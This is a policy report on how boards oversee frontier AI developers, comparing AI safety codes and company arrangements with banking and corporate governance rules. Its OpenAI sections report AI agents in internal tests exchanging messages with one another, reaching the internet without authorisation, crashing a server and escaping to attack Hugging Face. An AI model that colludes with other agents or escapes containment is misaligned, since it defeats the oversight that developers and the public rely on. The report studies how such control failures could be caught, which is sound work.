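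SB 53 leaves internal governance to each company's framework and doesn't require a board committee, a risk officer or independent directors. Its most concrete provision on boards requires companies to share whistleblowers' reports with directors every quarter, though they need not show a report to a director accused in it.

However, SB 53 can make a company's own promises about its board enforceable. If a framework states that a board committee approves every frontier release, and managers release a model without asking the committee, the Attorney General can seek a penalty. A legislature could combine this with the Accord's committee by requiring every framework to name such a committee and state what it may decide.

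### Stopping a release, expertise and disclosure

None of the three texts settles whether the committee can stop a release. Under the EU Code, a company may go ahead only if it judges the risks acceptable, but the company chooses who makes that judgement. A framework or model report counts as "confirmed" once it has the approvals required by the company's own procedures. The Accord's committee must "ensure" that someone fixes problems, which arguably implies some power over managers. But as the National Law Review pointed out, the text doesn't specify what the committee must do about a serious finding. The committee might order a halt, or it might only write to the chief executive with its concerns.

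*Who Can Say No?* (Rosenbacke, Rosenbacke and colleagues, 2026) argues that developers should publicly name the person who can stop the training or release of a model. The power to recommend a stop or request a delay would not count. The paper compares this to a rocket launch, where controllers at every station answer in turn and a single "no-go" holds the rocket. Stelling and colleagues found that current safety frameworks leave it unclear who makes the final decision or has a veto.

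The texts don't specify what a committee member needs to know. The Code calls for "suitable" people and bodies without defining the word, and a committee with no AI expertise would satisfy the Accord. A strict expertise requirement could create conflicts of interest, because many people who understand frontier models well have worked for a developer, own shares in one or hope to be hired by one. A sensible compromise would be to require at least one member with technical experience and give the others independent advisers.

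The committee also doesn't have to tell anyone outside the company about a disagreement. Signatories of the Code send the AI Office a report on each model, but the report doesn't have to include the views of directors who objected. Under the Accord, nobody outside the company hears anything. Overruled directors can resign or, in some cases, report a violation as whistleblowers. A better rule would require a company to notify the regulator before it releases a model over the committee's objection. The company would still make the decision, but it would find it much harder to ignore the committee quietly.

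### The duties directors already have

OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and Alphabet (Google's parent company) are Delaware corporations. Delaware law imposes two main duties on their directors. The duty of care requires them to inform themselves before they decide. The duty of loyalty requires them to act in good faith and put the company's interests ahead of their own.

Courts rarely hold directors liable for a poor decision. Under the business judgement rule, a judge will not second-guess directors who were informed, acted in good faith and had no conflict of interest. Delaware also lets companies excuse their directors from paying damages for breaches of the duty of care, and most large companies do so. Lawsuits over safety therefore usually depend on the duty of loyalty, which a company can't waive in this way.

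The leading case is *Caremark* (1996), which arose after a healthcare company paid about $250 million over allegations that it had illegally paid doctors. The court said that directors must make a good-faith effort to set up a system that brings important information to them. Delaware's Supreme Court later confirmed that directors can be liable if they utterly failed to set up any reporting system, or if they had one and consciously ignored what it showed. Liability in either case requires bad faith, which is much harder to prove than carelessness.

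For more than 20 years, almost all claims that directors had neglected to oversee their company were dismissed early. In *Marchand v. Barnhill* (2019), the Delaware Supreme Court let one proceed against the directors of Blue Bell, an ice cream maker whose products had caused a listeria outbreak that killed three people. Managers had received several warnings of contamination, but the board had no food safety committee and no regular process for hearing about food safety, which the court called "mission critical" for a company that makes only ice cream. The directors argued that regulators regularly inspected the plants, but the court held that these inspections did not show the board itself was monitoring safety.

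Two years later, a Delaware court allowed a similar claim to proceed against Boeing's directors after two 737 MAX crashes killed 346 people. Boeing's board had no committee responsible for aircraft safety and did not discuss it regularly. After the first crash, the directors treated the problem largely as one of public relations. They settled for $237.5 million, which insurers paid, and Boeing agreed to add a director with experience in aviation safety. Neither case ended with a court finding the directors liable.

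Severe risk from models could well count as "mission critical" at a company whose main business is frontier AI. A board that never discussed this risk and had no way of hearing about it would be in real danger of a lawsuit. But the duty is easy to meet, because a board that receives a quarterly safety report and asks a few questions has a reporting system, even if the report is poor and the directors misjudge it.

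Delaware courts have also been reluctant to extend these claims from illegal conduct to ordinary business risk. In 2009, a court dismissed a claim that Citigroup's directors should have noticed the bank's exposure to bad mortgages. The court reasoned that taking risks is part of running a bank. Without an AI safety law, directors could similarly argue that releasing a risky model was a business decision. SB 53 and the AI Act weaken this argument, since directors who knowingly let managers break the company's safety framework may now be letting the company break the law. These codes can therefore affect directors personally, even though the fines fall on the company.

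Meta's shareholders accused its directors and Mark Zuckerberg of failing to make the company obey a Federal Trade Commission privacy order. The defendants settled for $190 million in July 2025, on the second day of the trial.

Shareholders bring *Caremark* suits on the company's behalf, so any damages go to the company, and people injured by a model get nothing. The suits also come after the harm, so they are a poor remedy for a catastrophe. They are useful mainly because the prospect of being sued gives directors a reason to ask questions beforehand.

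### What changes in a public benefit corporation

Anthropic is a public benefit corporation, and so is OpenAI's business arm. In an ordinary Delaware company, directors may protect the public if they can connect this to shareholders' long-term interests. Directors of a public benefit corporation must balance shareholders' financial interests, the interests of people whom the company's conduct materially affects, and a public benefit stated in its charter.

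Suppose a month of extra testing would cost $80 million in profit. Directors of an ordinary company could still approve it, because a scandal might cost more. Directors of a public benefit corporation have more freedom and could approve it simply because it protects the public. But the board decides how to weigh these interests, as Mint's *OpenAI has deleted the word ‘safely' from its mission* explains, and it could also decide to release the model at once. Public benefit status therefore does little to restrain careless directors.

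Members of the public can't sue a board for balancing competing interests badly. Only shareholders who own at least 2% of the shares can. In a listed company, the threshold is 2% or $2 million worth of shares, whichever is less. OpenAI's foundation owns about a quarter of the business. Not For Private Gain (2026), a campaign critical of the restructuring, valued that stake at close to $200 billion, which implies that the whole company is worth about $800 billion and 2% of it about $16 billion. OpenAI is reportedly planning to list its shares in 2027 or sooner. That would lower the threshold to $2 million, so far more investors could sue.

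### OpenAI's foundation and safety committee

Any board could legally order managers to hold back a model, since managers act under its authority. Developers differ in practice in whether someone independent of the chief executive has a specific right to give that order and could use it without losing their position.

A nonprofit, now called the OpenAI Foundation, controls OpenAI's business by appointing its directors. In November 2023 the nonprofit's board dismissed the chief executive, Sam Altman, then reinstated him within days after nearly all the staff threatened to leave. According to Audacy's *OpenAI may move forward with new business structure, partnership with Microsoft*, this episode set off the company's effort to restructure. OpenAI first proposed removing the nonprofit from control, but dropped the proposal after the attorneys general of Delaware and California intervened. They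 accepted a revised plan in October 2025, subject to conditions.

The most unusual condition replaces the balancing of interests that a public benefit corporation normally requires. On safety and security issues, directors of the business may consider only OpenAI's mission of ensuring that artificial general intelligence benefits all of humanity. If a necessary safety delay would cost shareholders $300 million, the directors must ignore that loss. However, the rule applies only once they treat the matter as one of safety or security, and Not For Private Gain noted that OpenAI has not published how it interprets those words.

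The OpenAI Foundation's Safety and Security Committee oversees how OpenAI develops and releases models. The committee can require safeguards or halt a release even if OpenAI's own risk thresholds would permit it, according to the Delaware Department of Justice's *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025). The California Attorney General's (2025) agreement with OpenAI also requires a contract giving the committee an "effective approval right" over the business's actions on safety and security.

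The committee's chair, the computer scientist Zico Kolter, cannot be a director of the business, but he can attend all its board and committee meetings and receives the information its directors regularly get. The foundation must notify California before it materially changes the committee's authority, and a San Francisco court would resolve disputes about the agreement. This gives a public official a role in protecting a board committee's powers, which is rare.

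The committee has used its power. In court testimony quoted by Not For Private Gain, Kolter said that it had twice formally requested that a model be delayed, and that its requests for more data had delayed others. He reported no pushback. At the time of the restructuring, The Philadelphia Inquirer (2025) reported that a critic named Weissman called the nonprofit's control "illusory" because there was no evidence that it had ever imposed its values on the business. Kolter's testimony partly answers that objection, but outsiders still don't know which models the committee delayed, for how long or why.

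A right to delay a single model is probably easier to use than the power to dismiss a chief executive. In 2023, staff and investors reversed such a dismissal in less than a week. They have much less reason to oppose a short delay, which the committee can end when the problem is solved.

The arrangement has weaknesses. *OpenAI Report Card*, another critical assessment, counted only two of the foundation's 11 directors who did not also sit on the board of the business. The other nine must look after the mission on the foundation's board, while on the business's board they must also consider investors' interests, except on safety matters. The foundation may also give up the special shares that secure its control. It must give California at least 21 days' notice before it consents to a change of control, but the agreement doesn't expressly give the state a veto.

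The committee's clearest power is over releases, whereas the agents that attacked Hugging Face escaped during internal tests. The committee can also oversee development and require safeguards during it, but the agreement describes halting a release as the strongest of these measures. It is therefore uncertain whether the committee could stop a training run.

Managers make the ordinary release decisions. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* commits the company not to deploy a model whose remaining risk is above an acceptable level, and describes an internal Safety Advisory Group that makes recommendations. OpenAI also says in the document that this is its framework under SB 53, so it is harder for the company to defend the missing risk tiers for GPT-5.6 and GPT-6 Astra by pointing to its older Preparedness Framework.

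### Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust

Anthropic gave an outside body, the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a special class of shares that lets it elect a growing part of the board. The company announced the trust in 2023, and the trustees have no financial stake in Anthropic. The trust's choices have included Reed Hastings, co-founder of Netflix, in 2025 and Vas Narasimhan, chief executive of Novartis, in April 2026. Narasimhan's election gave directors chosen by the trust a majority on the board.

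The trust can't veto a release. Under the safety policy in force until February 2026, the chief executive and a "responsible scaling officer" decided whether a model's safeguards were sufficient, and informed the board and the trust. If the trustees thought a model too dangerous to release, they would have to persuade the directors or replace some of them. The model could be released before they succeeded, so their power works better against a gradual decline in standards than against one bad decision.

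Large enough majorities of Anthropic's shareholders can also change the trust's powers without the trustees' consent. The company described this as a safeguard in case the experiment failed, which is reasonable for an untested institution. But investors who agreed with each other could use it to remove the check when it became expensive. Rosenbacke and colleagues note that Anthropic is preparing a public listing, which will make the exact majority required more important.

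### Google, Meta and xAI

No comparable outside body stands behind the other three developers, and a founder or founders control the votes at each.

Google DeepMind develops Google's models. Under its published 2025 safety framework, serious risks go to internal councils of senior staff. Alphabet's board is above these councils, but Larry Page and Sergey Brin together hold a majority of shareholder votes. In 2025 Alphabet agreed to create a separate board committee for risk and compliance as part of a settlement with shareholders who had sued over its antitrust problems. That committee would be well suited to receive the Accord's reports if its members qualify as independent.

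Meta's February 2025 safety framework left release decisions to a leadership team. Zuckerberg is both chairman and chief executive, and he holds a majority of the votes, so at the next election he could remove directors who had blocked a release. The 2019 privacy settlement required Facebook to have an independent privacy committee whose members he could not dismiss alone, but the Accord's committee has no such protection. Meta has not signed the EU Code, so Measure 8.1 does not apply to it.

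xAI has signed the Code's safety chapter, so it has promised to assign all four responsibilities. Its own risk framework of August 2025 named people inside the company to deal with particular risks but described no board veto. xAI gave up its status as a public benefit corporation in 2024 and now belongs to SpaceX, where Elon Musk holds most of the votes. SpaceX is incorporated in Texas, so the Delaware oversight cases don't bind its directors directly.

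| Developer | Who normally decides on a release | Who else could delay or block it |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Managers, with advice from an internal safety group | The foundation's safety committee, which has a specific right to do so |
| Anthropic | The chief executive and responsible scaling officer, under the policy in force until February 2026 | The board; the trust only by choosing directors |
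| Google | Executives and internal councils | Alphabet's board, which two founders can replace |
| Meta | A leadership team | The board, which Zuckerberg can replace |
| xAI | Managers | SpaceX's board, which Musk can replace |

### Do directors know enough to object?

Directors can't use a right to stop a release if they learn of a danger too late. Most directors work part-time, and managers write most of what the board reads. Helen Toner, a member of the OpenAI board that dismissed Altman, said in 2024 that the directors had learned about the launch of ChatGPT from Twitter. The same problem was central to the Blue Bell case, in which managers knew about the listeria but the board didn't.

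OpenAI's arrangements have improved since then. The company has said that its safety committee receives regular reports on technical assessments and on the monitoring of released models, and meets representatives of the safety and security teams. The reports and meetings are useful, but OpenAI's employees still decide what goes into the reports.

The committee's powers can help only if it hears about problems in time, and the Hugging Face attack is a good test of whether it does. According to Not For Private Gain, an OpenAI team noticed as early as May that agents in separate tests were exchanging messages. On June 27, staff linked suspicious activity to a particular evaluation but advised that it did not need to be stopped. The agents crashed an internal server on July 4, and OpenAI resumed its cyber tests on July 7, before the attack. Nobody outside the company knows whether the committee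 heard about any of this at the time.

Giving directors more raw information would not solve the problem. The agents exchanged over 70,000 messages and files, and a director who spent ten seconds on each would need more than 190 hours. The staff who saw the warning signs also did not understand their importance until July, so an honest report in May might have mentioned them only briefly.

A fixed list of events that managers must report would help more. If such a list had required managers to report any unauthorised internet access by a model within 24 hours, the committee should have heard about it by June 28 at the latest, nine days before the tests resumed. Managers would no longer decide whether a listed event was important enough to mention. But the list would miss dangers that nobody had thought of, and if it were too long, directors would stop reading the alerts.

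The committee also needs staff to interpret what it receives. Not For Private Gain found no public evidence that OpenAI's foundation had anyone dedicated to overseeing the business, although it had hired people for its charitable work. Even five analysts with access to internal systems could follow up a strange test result in a way that part-time directors can't. The analysts should report to the committee, which should also set their pay. A chief risk officer will also speak more freely if the chief executive needs the committee's consent to dismiss them.

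Expert directors ask better questions. In September 2026 Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher who had evaluated frontier models for the US government, joined the OpenAI Foundation's board and its safety committee. According to the foundation, he is also a non-voting observer on the board of the business. Christiano (2026) wrote in *Personal statement on joining the OpenAI board* that the AI industry, including OpenAI, was not on track to reduce the risk of losing control to an acceptable level. A director who says this publicly on his first day is unlikely to accept reassurance easily. But he can only judge what he can see, and he urged outsiders to judge developers by behaviour and results they can verify.

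Outside assessors can give directors an account that managers did not write. On November 16, OpenAI signed agreements with four research organisations to examine its models from inside the company. One of them, Apollo Research, is sending six people for four months. According to thezvi's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, OpenAI may ask for confidential material to be removed from Apollo's published reports, but not simply because a finding is unfavourable. There is a good case for keeping some material from the public, but hardly any for keeping it from the safety committee, which should receive the full reports directly and be able to talk to the assessors without managers present.

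Employees are the board's other independent source of information, but they will speak up only if they feel safe. In October 2026, Korbak, Wang and Balesni, three safety researchers whom OpenAI had just dismissed, wrote to its safety committee and two other advisory bodies. In *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*, they warned that the dismissals had made former colleagues afraid to speak openly and work with outside experts. OpenAI replied that the three had broken clear rules on handling sensitive information and that it had never dismissed anyone for raising concerns, according to Financial Express' *OpenAI defends firing three safety researchers after ‘significant breach of trust’*.

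An outsider can't tell which account is right, and the fear could be real even if the dismissals were justified. The committee is well placed to find out, because it could commission the kind of anonymous survey that Measure 8.3 suggests, see the answers before managers do, and compare them with answers from before October.

Some of these remedies would slow a company down, and directors who received constant alerts might begin to manage the company instead of overseeing it. Rosenbacke and colleagues propose a modest first step that avoids much of this. For each important decision, the company would record who challenged it beforehand, what they said and who decided. It would then publish how many decisions changed after a challenge, and whether anyone had ever used or tested the power to stop. OpenAI could already report two formal delays. If a developer reported zero, its directors would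 have to explain whether they had found nothing to question or had never had the chance to ask, though a zero would not necessarily mean the developer was careless.

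## How these board duties compare with other governance codes

The AI codes mostly leave open who must sign off on a company's controls, what makes a director independent and what happens to anyone who neglects these duties. Older governance codes answer more of these questions, often in response to a scandal or financial crisis.

The UK Corporate Governance Code applies to companies listed in London, and King V is meant for South African organisations of every kind. The Basel Committee, an international group of central banks and bank supervisors, publishes principles for banks that each country applies through its own laws. Banks in Britain also fall under the Senior Managers Regime, which makes named people answerable for specific tasks. The UK government's Cyber Governance Code lists voluntary actions for boards to take on a technical risk. After accounting frauds at Enron and WorldCom,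 the US Congress passed the Sarbanes-Oxley Act in 2002, which requires executives to certify their companies' financial controls and auditors to test them.

### Whose interests the board protects

Under the UK Code, which the FRC maintains, the board promotes the company's long-term success, "generating value for shareholders and contributing to wider society". British company law has a similar order of priority, requiring directors to promote the company's success for the benefit of its shareholders and to consider employees, customers and the community as they do so. This duty is rarely enforced, as *Directors' duties in the age of agentic Artificial Intelligence* (2026) notes, and a member of the public hurt by a product cannot sue over it.

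IoDSA's King V is broader and states that directors should take responsibility for their organisation's expected impact on the environment, society and future generations. But they must still act in the organisation's best interests, so King V would be little help to a board facing a real conflict between profit and public safety.

Bank rules come closest to what a frontier developer needs. The Basel Committee on Banking Supervision's *Corporate governance* (2026) ranks shareholders' interests below those of depositors, particularly at retail banks. A bank's owners keep the profits from a risky strategy, while depositors and taxpayers may bear much of the loss if it fails. A frontier developer's shareholders are in a similar position. However, a depositor has a contract with the bank and usually a government guarantee, whereas a bystander in an AI disaster has neither.

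The AI codes are unusual because they start from harm to the public. Yet the EU Code, SB 53 and the White House Accord do not tell directors to put the public first when safety and profit conflict. OpenAI's directors have that instruction only because of the company's agreement with two attorneys general.

### What boards and executives must sign

The UK Code's newest duty, Provision 29, applies to financial years starting on or after January 1, 2026. A board should review the company's controls at least once a year and declare in the annual report whether the "material" ones were effective on the last day of the financial year. It should also describe any material controls that were not effective and what the company is doing about them. The provision covers operational and compliance controls as well as financial ones, so an AI company's declaration could include its safeguards against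 theft of model weights.

Each board decides which controls are material. Most companies seem to have identified between 30 and 50, according to the FRC's *Provision 29 Mythbuster* (2026). Companies do not have to list these controls, describe how they tested them or hire outsiders to check them. They do not have to report a control that failed during the year if they had fixed it by year-end, unless the failure had become public.

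Suppose a developer's network monitoring breaks down in March, lets an AI agent reach the internet, and works again by November. If nobody outside the company found out, the board could declare that its controls were effective at the end of December without mentioning the incident.

Few companies were close to the new standard before it took effect. Of 100 companies in a 2023 sample, 84 reported that they had reviewed their controls and 69 reported on whether the controls were effective, according to the FRC's *Overview of the Corporate Governance Code 2024*. Only 27 covered all their material controls. The first declarations under Provision 29 will appear in 2027, so there is no evidence yet on whether investors will learn much from them.

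Sarbanes-Oxley is narrower but much stricter. The chief executive and chief financial officer must personally certify each quarterly and annual report and state that they have evaluated the controls behind it. Section 404 requires managers to assess those controls every year and, at larger companies, requires the outside auditor to give its own opinion on them. These duties concern only financial reporting, so even a perfect report from Meta would not show whether it could contain its models.

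King V includes specific board duties on AI, though it has no such certificate. The board should ensure that people can oversee and override automated systems to a degree that matches the risk, and that someone is clearly accountable for what the systems do. These duties cover organisations that develop AI as well as those that buy it. King V also lists nine values for AI, such as fairness and explainability, but doesn't explain how a board could tell whether a system met them.

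The UK government's *Cyber Governance Code of Practice* (2025) sets out 22 actions for boards. They include deciding how much cyber risk to accept, requiring formal reports at least quarterly, and checking that the company rehearses its incident plan every year. In 16 of the 22, the board has to "gain assurance", which means becoming confident that something works, often through an audit or review. This suits part-time directors who can't inspect a firewall themselves, but they still have to judge how much proof is enough.

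Bank boards approve a risk appetite statement, which sets in advance, partly in numbers, how much risk of each type the bank will take. Under the Basel principles, a bank should also delay a new product until it can manage the risks. The EU Code has a similar rule for models whose risks are unacceptable, but the Accord has none.

### How independent the directors must be

At least half of a British board, excluding the chair, should be independent non-executives, as should every member of the audit committee. Sarbanes-Oxley also requires a listed company's audit committee to be fully independent. The Basel principles call for a risk committee with an independent majority and an independent chair who does not chair the board or any other committee. Under King V, a separate risk committee needs only one independent member.

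The codes' definitions of independence are more useful for AI than their rules on how many directors must be independent. Under the UK Code, a director's independence is in doubt if she worked for the company in the past five years or had a material business relationship with it in the past three. Holding share options, having close family ties to senior staff, representing a major shareholder and serving for more than nine years also count against her. King V adds owning shares that make up a significant part of her personal wealth. A board may still call such a director independent, but it has to explain why.

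The Accord sets no test for whether a director is independent. Under King V, a company would have to justify calling a director independent if that person were a major investor or an executive of a large customer. Stricter definitions like this would also affect how developers pay directors, because American technology companies often pay them largely in shares.

### Who answers personally

Before 2016, British regulators struggled to hold individual bankers responsible for breaches. The law firm Shepherd and Wedderburn explained that committee decisions and overlapping reporting lines made it hard to identify who was responsible. A parliamentary commission complained in 2013 that senior executives sheltered behind an "accountability firewall".

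Under the Senior Managers Regime, which began on March 7, 2016, a bank divides its main responsibilities among senior managers, and each manager has a written statement of their responsibilities. Regulators approve each manager before they take the job. If the bank then breaks a rule, the regulator can look up who was responsible for that area and fine or ban that person, provided it can show that they did not take reasonable steps to prevent the breach. The original plan required managers to prove their innocence, but the government dropped this requirement, as Financial Reporter's *'Reckless' senior bankers face jail under new law* describes.

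*Is the Senior Managers and Certification Regime Changing Banking for Good?* points out that the regime extends liability well beyond directors. For example, the British bank TSB moved its customers to a new computer system in April 2018, and many of them lost access to their accounts. Five years later, the Prudential Regulation Authority (PRA), which supervises banks, fined TSB's former chief information officer £81,620 for failing to take reasonable steps to supervise the supplier. The case is a good precedent for AI because the PRA held a technical manager responsible for a technical failure, but the fine was small and took a long time.

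British law also makes reckless mismanagement a crime, punishable by up to seven years in prison, but only if it causes a bank to fail. Under Sarbanes-Oxley, an executive who wilfully certifies a false report faces up to 20 years. Convictions are hard to obtain, and the first chief executive charged under this provision, Richard Scrushy of HealthSouth, was acquitted in 2005.

The UK Code makes the whole board responsible, and King V says that a board remains accountable for tasks it delegates to a committee. The Cyber Governance Code calls for an executive and a non-executive owner of cyber risk, but neither faces a penalty. The penalties attached to the AI codes apply to companies. The EU Code comes closest to personal responsibility because a signatory must say who does what, but the AI Act does not fine the people the signatory names.

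### What becomes public and what follows a failure

A Sarbanes-Oxley assessment goes into a public filing, and the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) can punish a company for a false one. British listing rules require companies to report on Provision 29 but leave shareholders to judge the content, as the FRC notes. The Cyber Governance Code is voluntary, as techUK's *Government publishes Cyber Governance Code of Practice* confirms. Companies that follow it don't have to publish anything, and those that ignore it face no penalty.

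Banks give their supervisors information that the public never sees. Under the Basel principles, a board should record dissenting opinions and show its records to the supervisor on request. A bank that removes its chief risk officer should announce the removal publicly and discuss the reasons with the supervisor. No AI code has equivalent provisions. However, SB 53 requires a large developer to publish its safety framework and a summary of its assessments of catastrophic risk, which is more than most governance codes require about any single danger.

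| Code | Whose interests come first | What the board or executives must do | Independence | Personal liability under the code | Made public | After a failure |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| UK Code | Shareholders | Declare whether material controls are effective | Half the board; all of the audit committee | None | Declaration in the annual report | Shareholders judge |
| King V | The organisation, including its effects on society | Oversee risk, technology and AI | Most non-executives | None | Standard disclosure form | Explanation; listing rules for some duties |
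| Basel principles | Depositors | Approve limits on risk | Majority of the risk committee | Left to national law | Governance, main risks, removal of the risk officer | Supervisor steps in |
| Senior Managers Regime | Customers and financial stability | Assign every main responsibility to a named person | Not its subject | Fine or ban | Names of senior managers | Action against the person, the bank or both |
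| Cyber Governance Code | The organisation | Carry out 22 actions | A non-executive owner of the risk | None | Nothing | Nothing |
| Sarbanes-Oxley | Investors | Certify and assess financial controls | All of the audit committee | Fine or prison for false certificates | Assessment and, at larger companies, auditor's opinion | SEC or prosecutors |
| EU Code | The public | Assign responsibility for risk and oversee resources | Committee or other independent body, under the safe harbour | None | Summaries where necessary | AI Act fines on the company |
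| SB 53 | The public | Receive whistleblower reports; otherwise left to the company | None required | None | Framework and transparency reports | Up to $1 million per violation |
| White House Accord | Not stated | Oversee controls and audits through a committee | Required but undefined | None | Nothing | Harm to reputation |

### Did the Senior Managers Regime change behaviour?

In the main official study, the PRA's *Evaluation of the Senior Managers and Certification Regime* (2020), about 95% of the 120 firms surveyed said the regime had a positive effect on individual behaviour. Reid pointed out in *Evaluating the outcomes of SMCR* that the sample was less than 10% of some 1,500 firms. The more serious problem is that the firms were answering their own regulator.

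The banks' trade association surveyed 60 senior managers at 25 institutions and similarly concluded that banks had become more cautious about risk, according to Mondaq's *Banks are now less likely to take risks*. It found less evidence of change among other staff. Neither survey compared these firms with similar ones outside the regime, so other reforms after the financial crisis could explain much of the improvement.

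Penalties were rare. The PRA received 16 reports of senior managers breaking its conduct rules in about four and a half years, according to Simmons & Simmons' *PRA Report*. About 7,850 people held approved posts at the time, so there was roughly one report for every 490 people. Over a similar period, the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), which polices how financial firms treat customers and markets, opened 34 investigations, closed 11 without action and imposed one fine, according to MoneyAge's *Only 34 FCA investigations made in four and a half years*.

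MoneyAge compared this single fine with the almost 50,000 firms under the regime, but about 48,000 of them had joined only in December 2019, nine months before the count ended. Even allowing for that, the figures could mean either that managers behaved well because they feared punishment or that few had much to fear, and they don't show which.

Frontier developers might worry that personal liability would scare off good candidates. Interviews reported by Oxford Law Blogs (2024) suggested that the regime had little effect on recruitment, and they did not support stories of candidates demanding "danger money". But firms suffered from slow approvals, especially of candidates from abroad or from less regulated industries. DLA Piper's *PRA evaluation of the Senior Managers and Certification Regime* reports that the PRA also identified a lack of diversity in recruitment as an unintended consequence.

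Approvals are now faster. The FCA (2026) reported that in the latest quarter the PRA decided all applications within three months, and 98% within two. HFW's *Key update on SM&CR reforms* reports that the government and both regulators want to halve the regime's burden while keeping individual accountability. As part of this, they plan to replace the separate certification system, under which firms check each year that many less senior staff are fit for their jobs. British officials therefore still see value in naming the people at the top, but are less sure about the paperwork for less senior staff.

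### What Sarbanes-Oxley cost and achieved

The evidence on section 404 is better because Congress and the SEC exempted some companies and not others. Peter Iliev's *The Effect of SOX Section 404* (2010) compared companies just above and just below $75 million in publicly held shares, the threshold at which the duty first applied. Compliance made reported earnings more conservative, as Congress had intended, but audit fees nearly doubled and small companies lost market value overall.

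Larger companies could bear the cost more easily. An SEC survey published in 2009 found that full compliance cost an average of about $2.9 million a year, falling to $2.3 million after regulators told auditors to concentrate on the most important controls. For a frontier developer with billions in revenue, that cost would be trivial.

*Benefits and Costs of Sarbanes-Oxley Section 404(b) Exemption* (2017), by Weili Ge, Allison Koester and Sarah McVay, estimates that small companies saved $388 million in audit fees between 2007 and 2014 because no auditor had to test their controls. But some failed to find or admit weaknesses, which led to an estimated $719 million in lost earnings. By these estimates, the exemption cost nearly twice as much as it saved. This conflicts with Iliev's result, though his study covered the expensive first years of compliance.

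*How Effective Is Internal Control Reporting under SOX 404?* (Sarah Rice and David Weber, 2012) examines companies that had to correct their accounts because of weak controls. Only a minority had disclosed the weaknesses while the errors were happening. Auditors had a detailed accounting standard to work with and still missed most of these problems, so there is little reason to expect a certificate of AI safety to be more reliable in its early years.

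### Risk committees and bank losses

Andrew Ellul and Vijay Yerramilli, in *Stronger Risk Controls, Lower Risk* (2013), scored large American bank holding companies on the strength of their risk management. Their index included whether the bank had a chief risk officer, how that officer's pay compared with the chief executive's, and whether the board's risk committee was experienced and met often. Banks that scored higher before the financial crisis of 2007 and 2008 had fewer bad loans and better returns during it.

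Vincent Aebi, Gabriele Sabato and Markus Schmid (2012) found that banks whose risk officer reported directly to the board did better in the financial crisis than those whose risk officer reported to the chief executive. Standard measures of good governance, such as the share of independent directors, mostly made no difference or were associated with worse results.

David Erkens, Mingyi Hung and Pedro Matos (2012) found the same pattern in 296 financial firms from 30 countries. Firms with more independent boards had worse share returns during the crisis, partly because they raised new capital, which protected lenders at the expense of existing shareholders. Firms with more of their shares owned by large investors had taken more risk before the crisis. An AI code should therefore not assume that independent directors who answer to shareholders will make a company cautious.

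These studies show correlations. A cautious bank will probably both hire a powerful risk officer and make safer loans, so giving a reckless bank the same officer might achieve much less than the correlations suggest. The samples are also small for studying rare disasters.

A board committee may achieve little by itself. The risk committee of Silicon Valley Bank's board met 18 times in 2022, but the bank had no chief risk officer for about eight months of that year, and it collapsed in March 2023. According to the Federal Reserve's review, when the bank's models showed too much exposure to rising interest rates, managers changed the models' assumptions instead of reducing the exposure.

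### What an AI code could borrow

The Senior Managers Regime's written statements of responsibility would work well for frontier AI developers. They don't depend on shareholders, so they would suit private and founder-controlled companies. The regime also doesn't need an agreed measure of model safety, because the regulator judges whether the responsible person took reasonable steps given what they knew.

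Under such a regime, a regulator could have asked OpenAI's executive responsible for containment what they learned and did in the ten days between the June 27 warning and the resumed cyber tests that preceded the Hugging Face attack. The regulator would not have needed to prove first how dangerous the model was.

The approach would also take much less work for AI than for banking. If five developers each named ten people, the regulator would have 50 people to keep track of, compared with the PRA's 7,850. It could interview every candidate, whereas the PRA interviewed about 5%. However, most candidates would come from a lightly regulated industry, and in British banking such candidates took longest to approve. Leaving the top safety job empty for three months could do more harm than a poor appointment, so a stand-in should be able to start at once.

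Managers who fear personal liability may stop putting their worries in writing or may keep bad news from the regulator, and the surveys of bankers would not reveal this. An AI regime should therefore treat a prompt, honest report as strong evidence that a manager took reasonable steps. The chief executive should also keep overall responsibility, or a founder could make risky decisions and leave a subordinate to answer for them.

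The Basel rules on chief risk officers would be easy to adopt. A risk officer should have no other executive job, report directly to the board or its risk committee, and be removed only with the board's approval. Safety staff could still work closely with researchers, because the rules only prevent one person from being responsible for both speed and caution. Bank regulators also have some evidence that the reporting line matters, while the EU Code's drafters have less evidence for most of their choices.

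AI codes could also copy King V's definition of independence almost word for word and call for companies to pay safety committee members in cash. It would help to record directors' dissent in the minutes, as banks do. If two directors opposed a release, the regulator could then read their reasons even if the company never announced the disagreement.

### What does not carry over easily

Provision 29 relies on shareholders to judge a board's declaration, so for catastrophic AI risk it has the same weakness as comply-or-explain. A declaration about AI controls should go to a regulator that can question it.

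The British and American rules also assess controls on a single day at the end of the year. An AI declaration should cover the whole year and include failures that the company has since repaired, because a company can correct its accounts afterwards but can't usefully recover stolen model weights. Quarterly reports, the minimum under the Cyber Governance Code, would also be too slow on their own. The ten days between the warning and the resumed tests at OpenAI could easily have fallen between two reports.

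Sarbanes-Oxley depends on accounting standards. An auditor can compare a company's reported revenue with its contracts and bank records, and other auditors would usually reach a similar answer. There is no equivalent standard for judging whether a model is safe. If a law made chief executives certify that their models were safe, honest executives could not sign with confidence, and the others would sign statements that their lawyers had worded to be meaningless.

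Executives could still certify narrower facts. A chief executive might certify that two employees approved every copy of the weights, that an outside laboratory finished its tests before each release, and that monitoring covered every agent with internet access. An auditor could check each statement against logs and dates. A false certificate would be much easier to punish than a bad judgement about risk, though the certificate would not prove that the safeguards were good enough.

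Courts can also recognise very poor risk management without an exact standard. *Law at the Speed of AI* (Blycha, Myint and colleagues, 2026) cites a 2022 Australian case in which a court held that RI Advice, a financial advice company, had broken the law by managing a known cyber risk inadequately. Such cases help with obvious neglect, but they would be less useful against a developer that had done what its competitors did and still caused a disaster.

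Banks often hold back part of a senior employee's bonus for several years so they can cancel it if risks turn out badly. This works less well for rare catastrophes. If reckless practices created a 1% chance of disaster each year, an executive whose bonus was at risk for five years would still keep it about 95% of the time. A developer should instead withhold pay for breaches it can observe, such as skipping a required test, whether or not anyone was hurt.

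The legal trigger would have to change as well. The UK Code covers companies with a London listing, and Sarbanes-Oxley's main duties cover publicly traded companies. According to the FRC, large private British companies only have to disclose their governance arrangements, and they can use a separate set of voluntary principles as a framework. OpenAI and Anthropic became powerful enough to pose severe risks while they were still private. An AI code should therefore apply to companies based on what they build, as SB 53 and the AI Act already do, rather than how they raise money.

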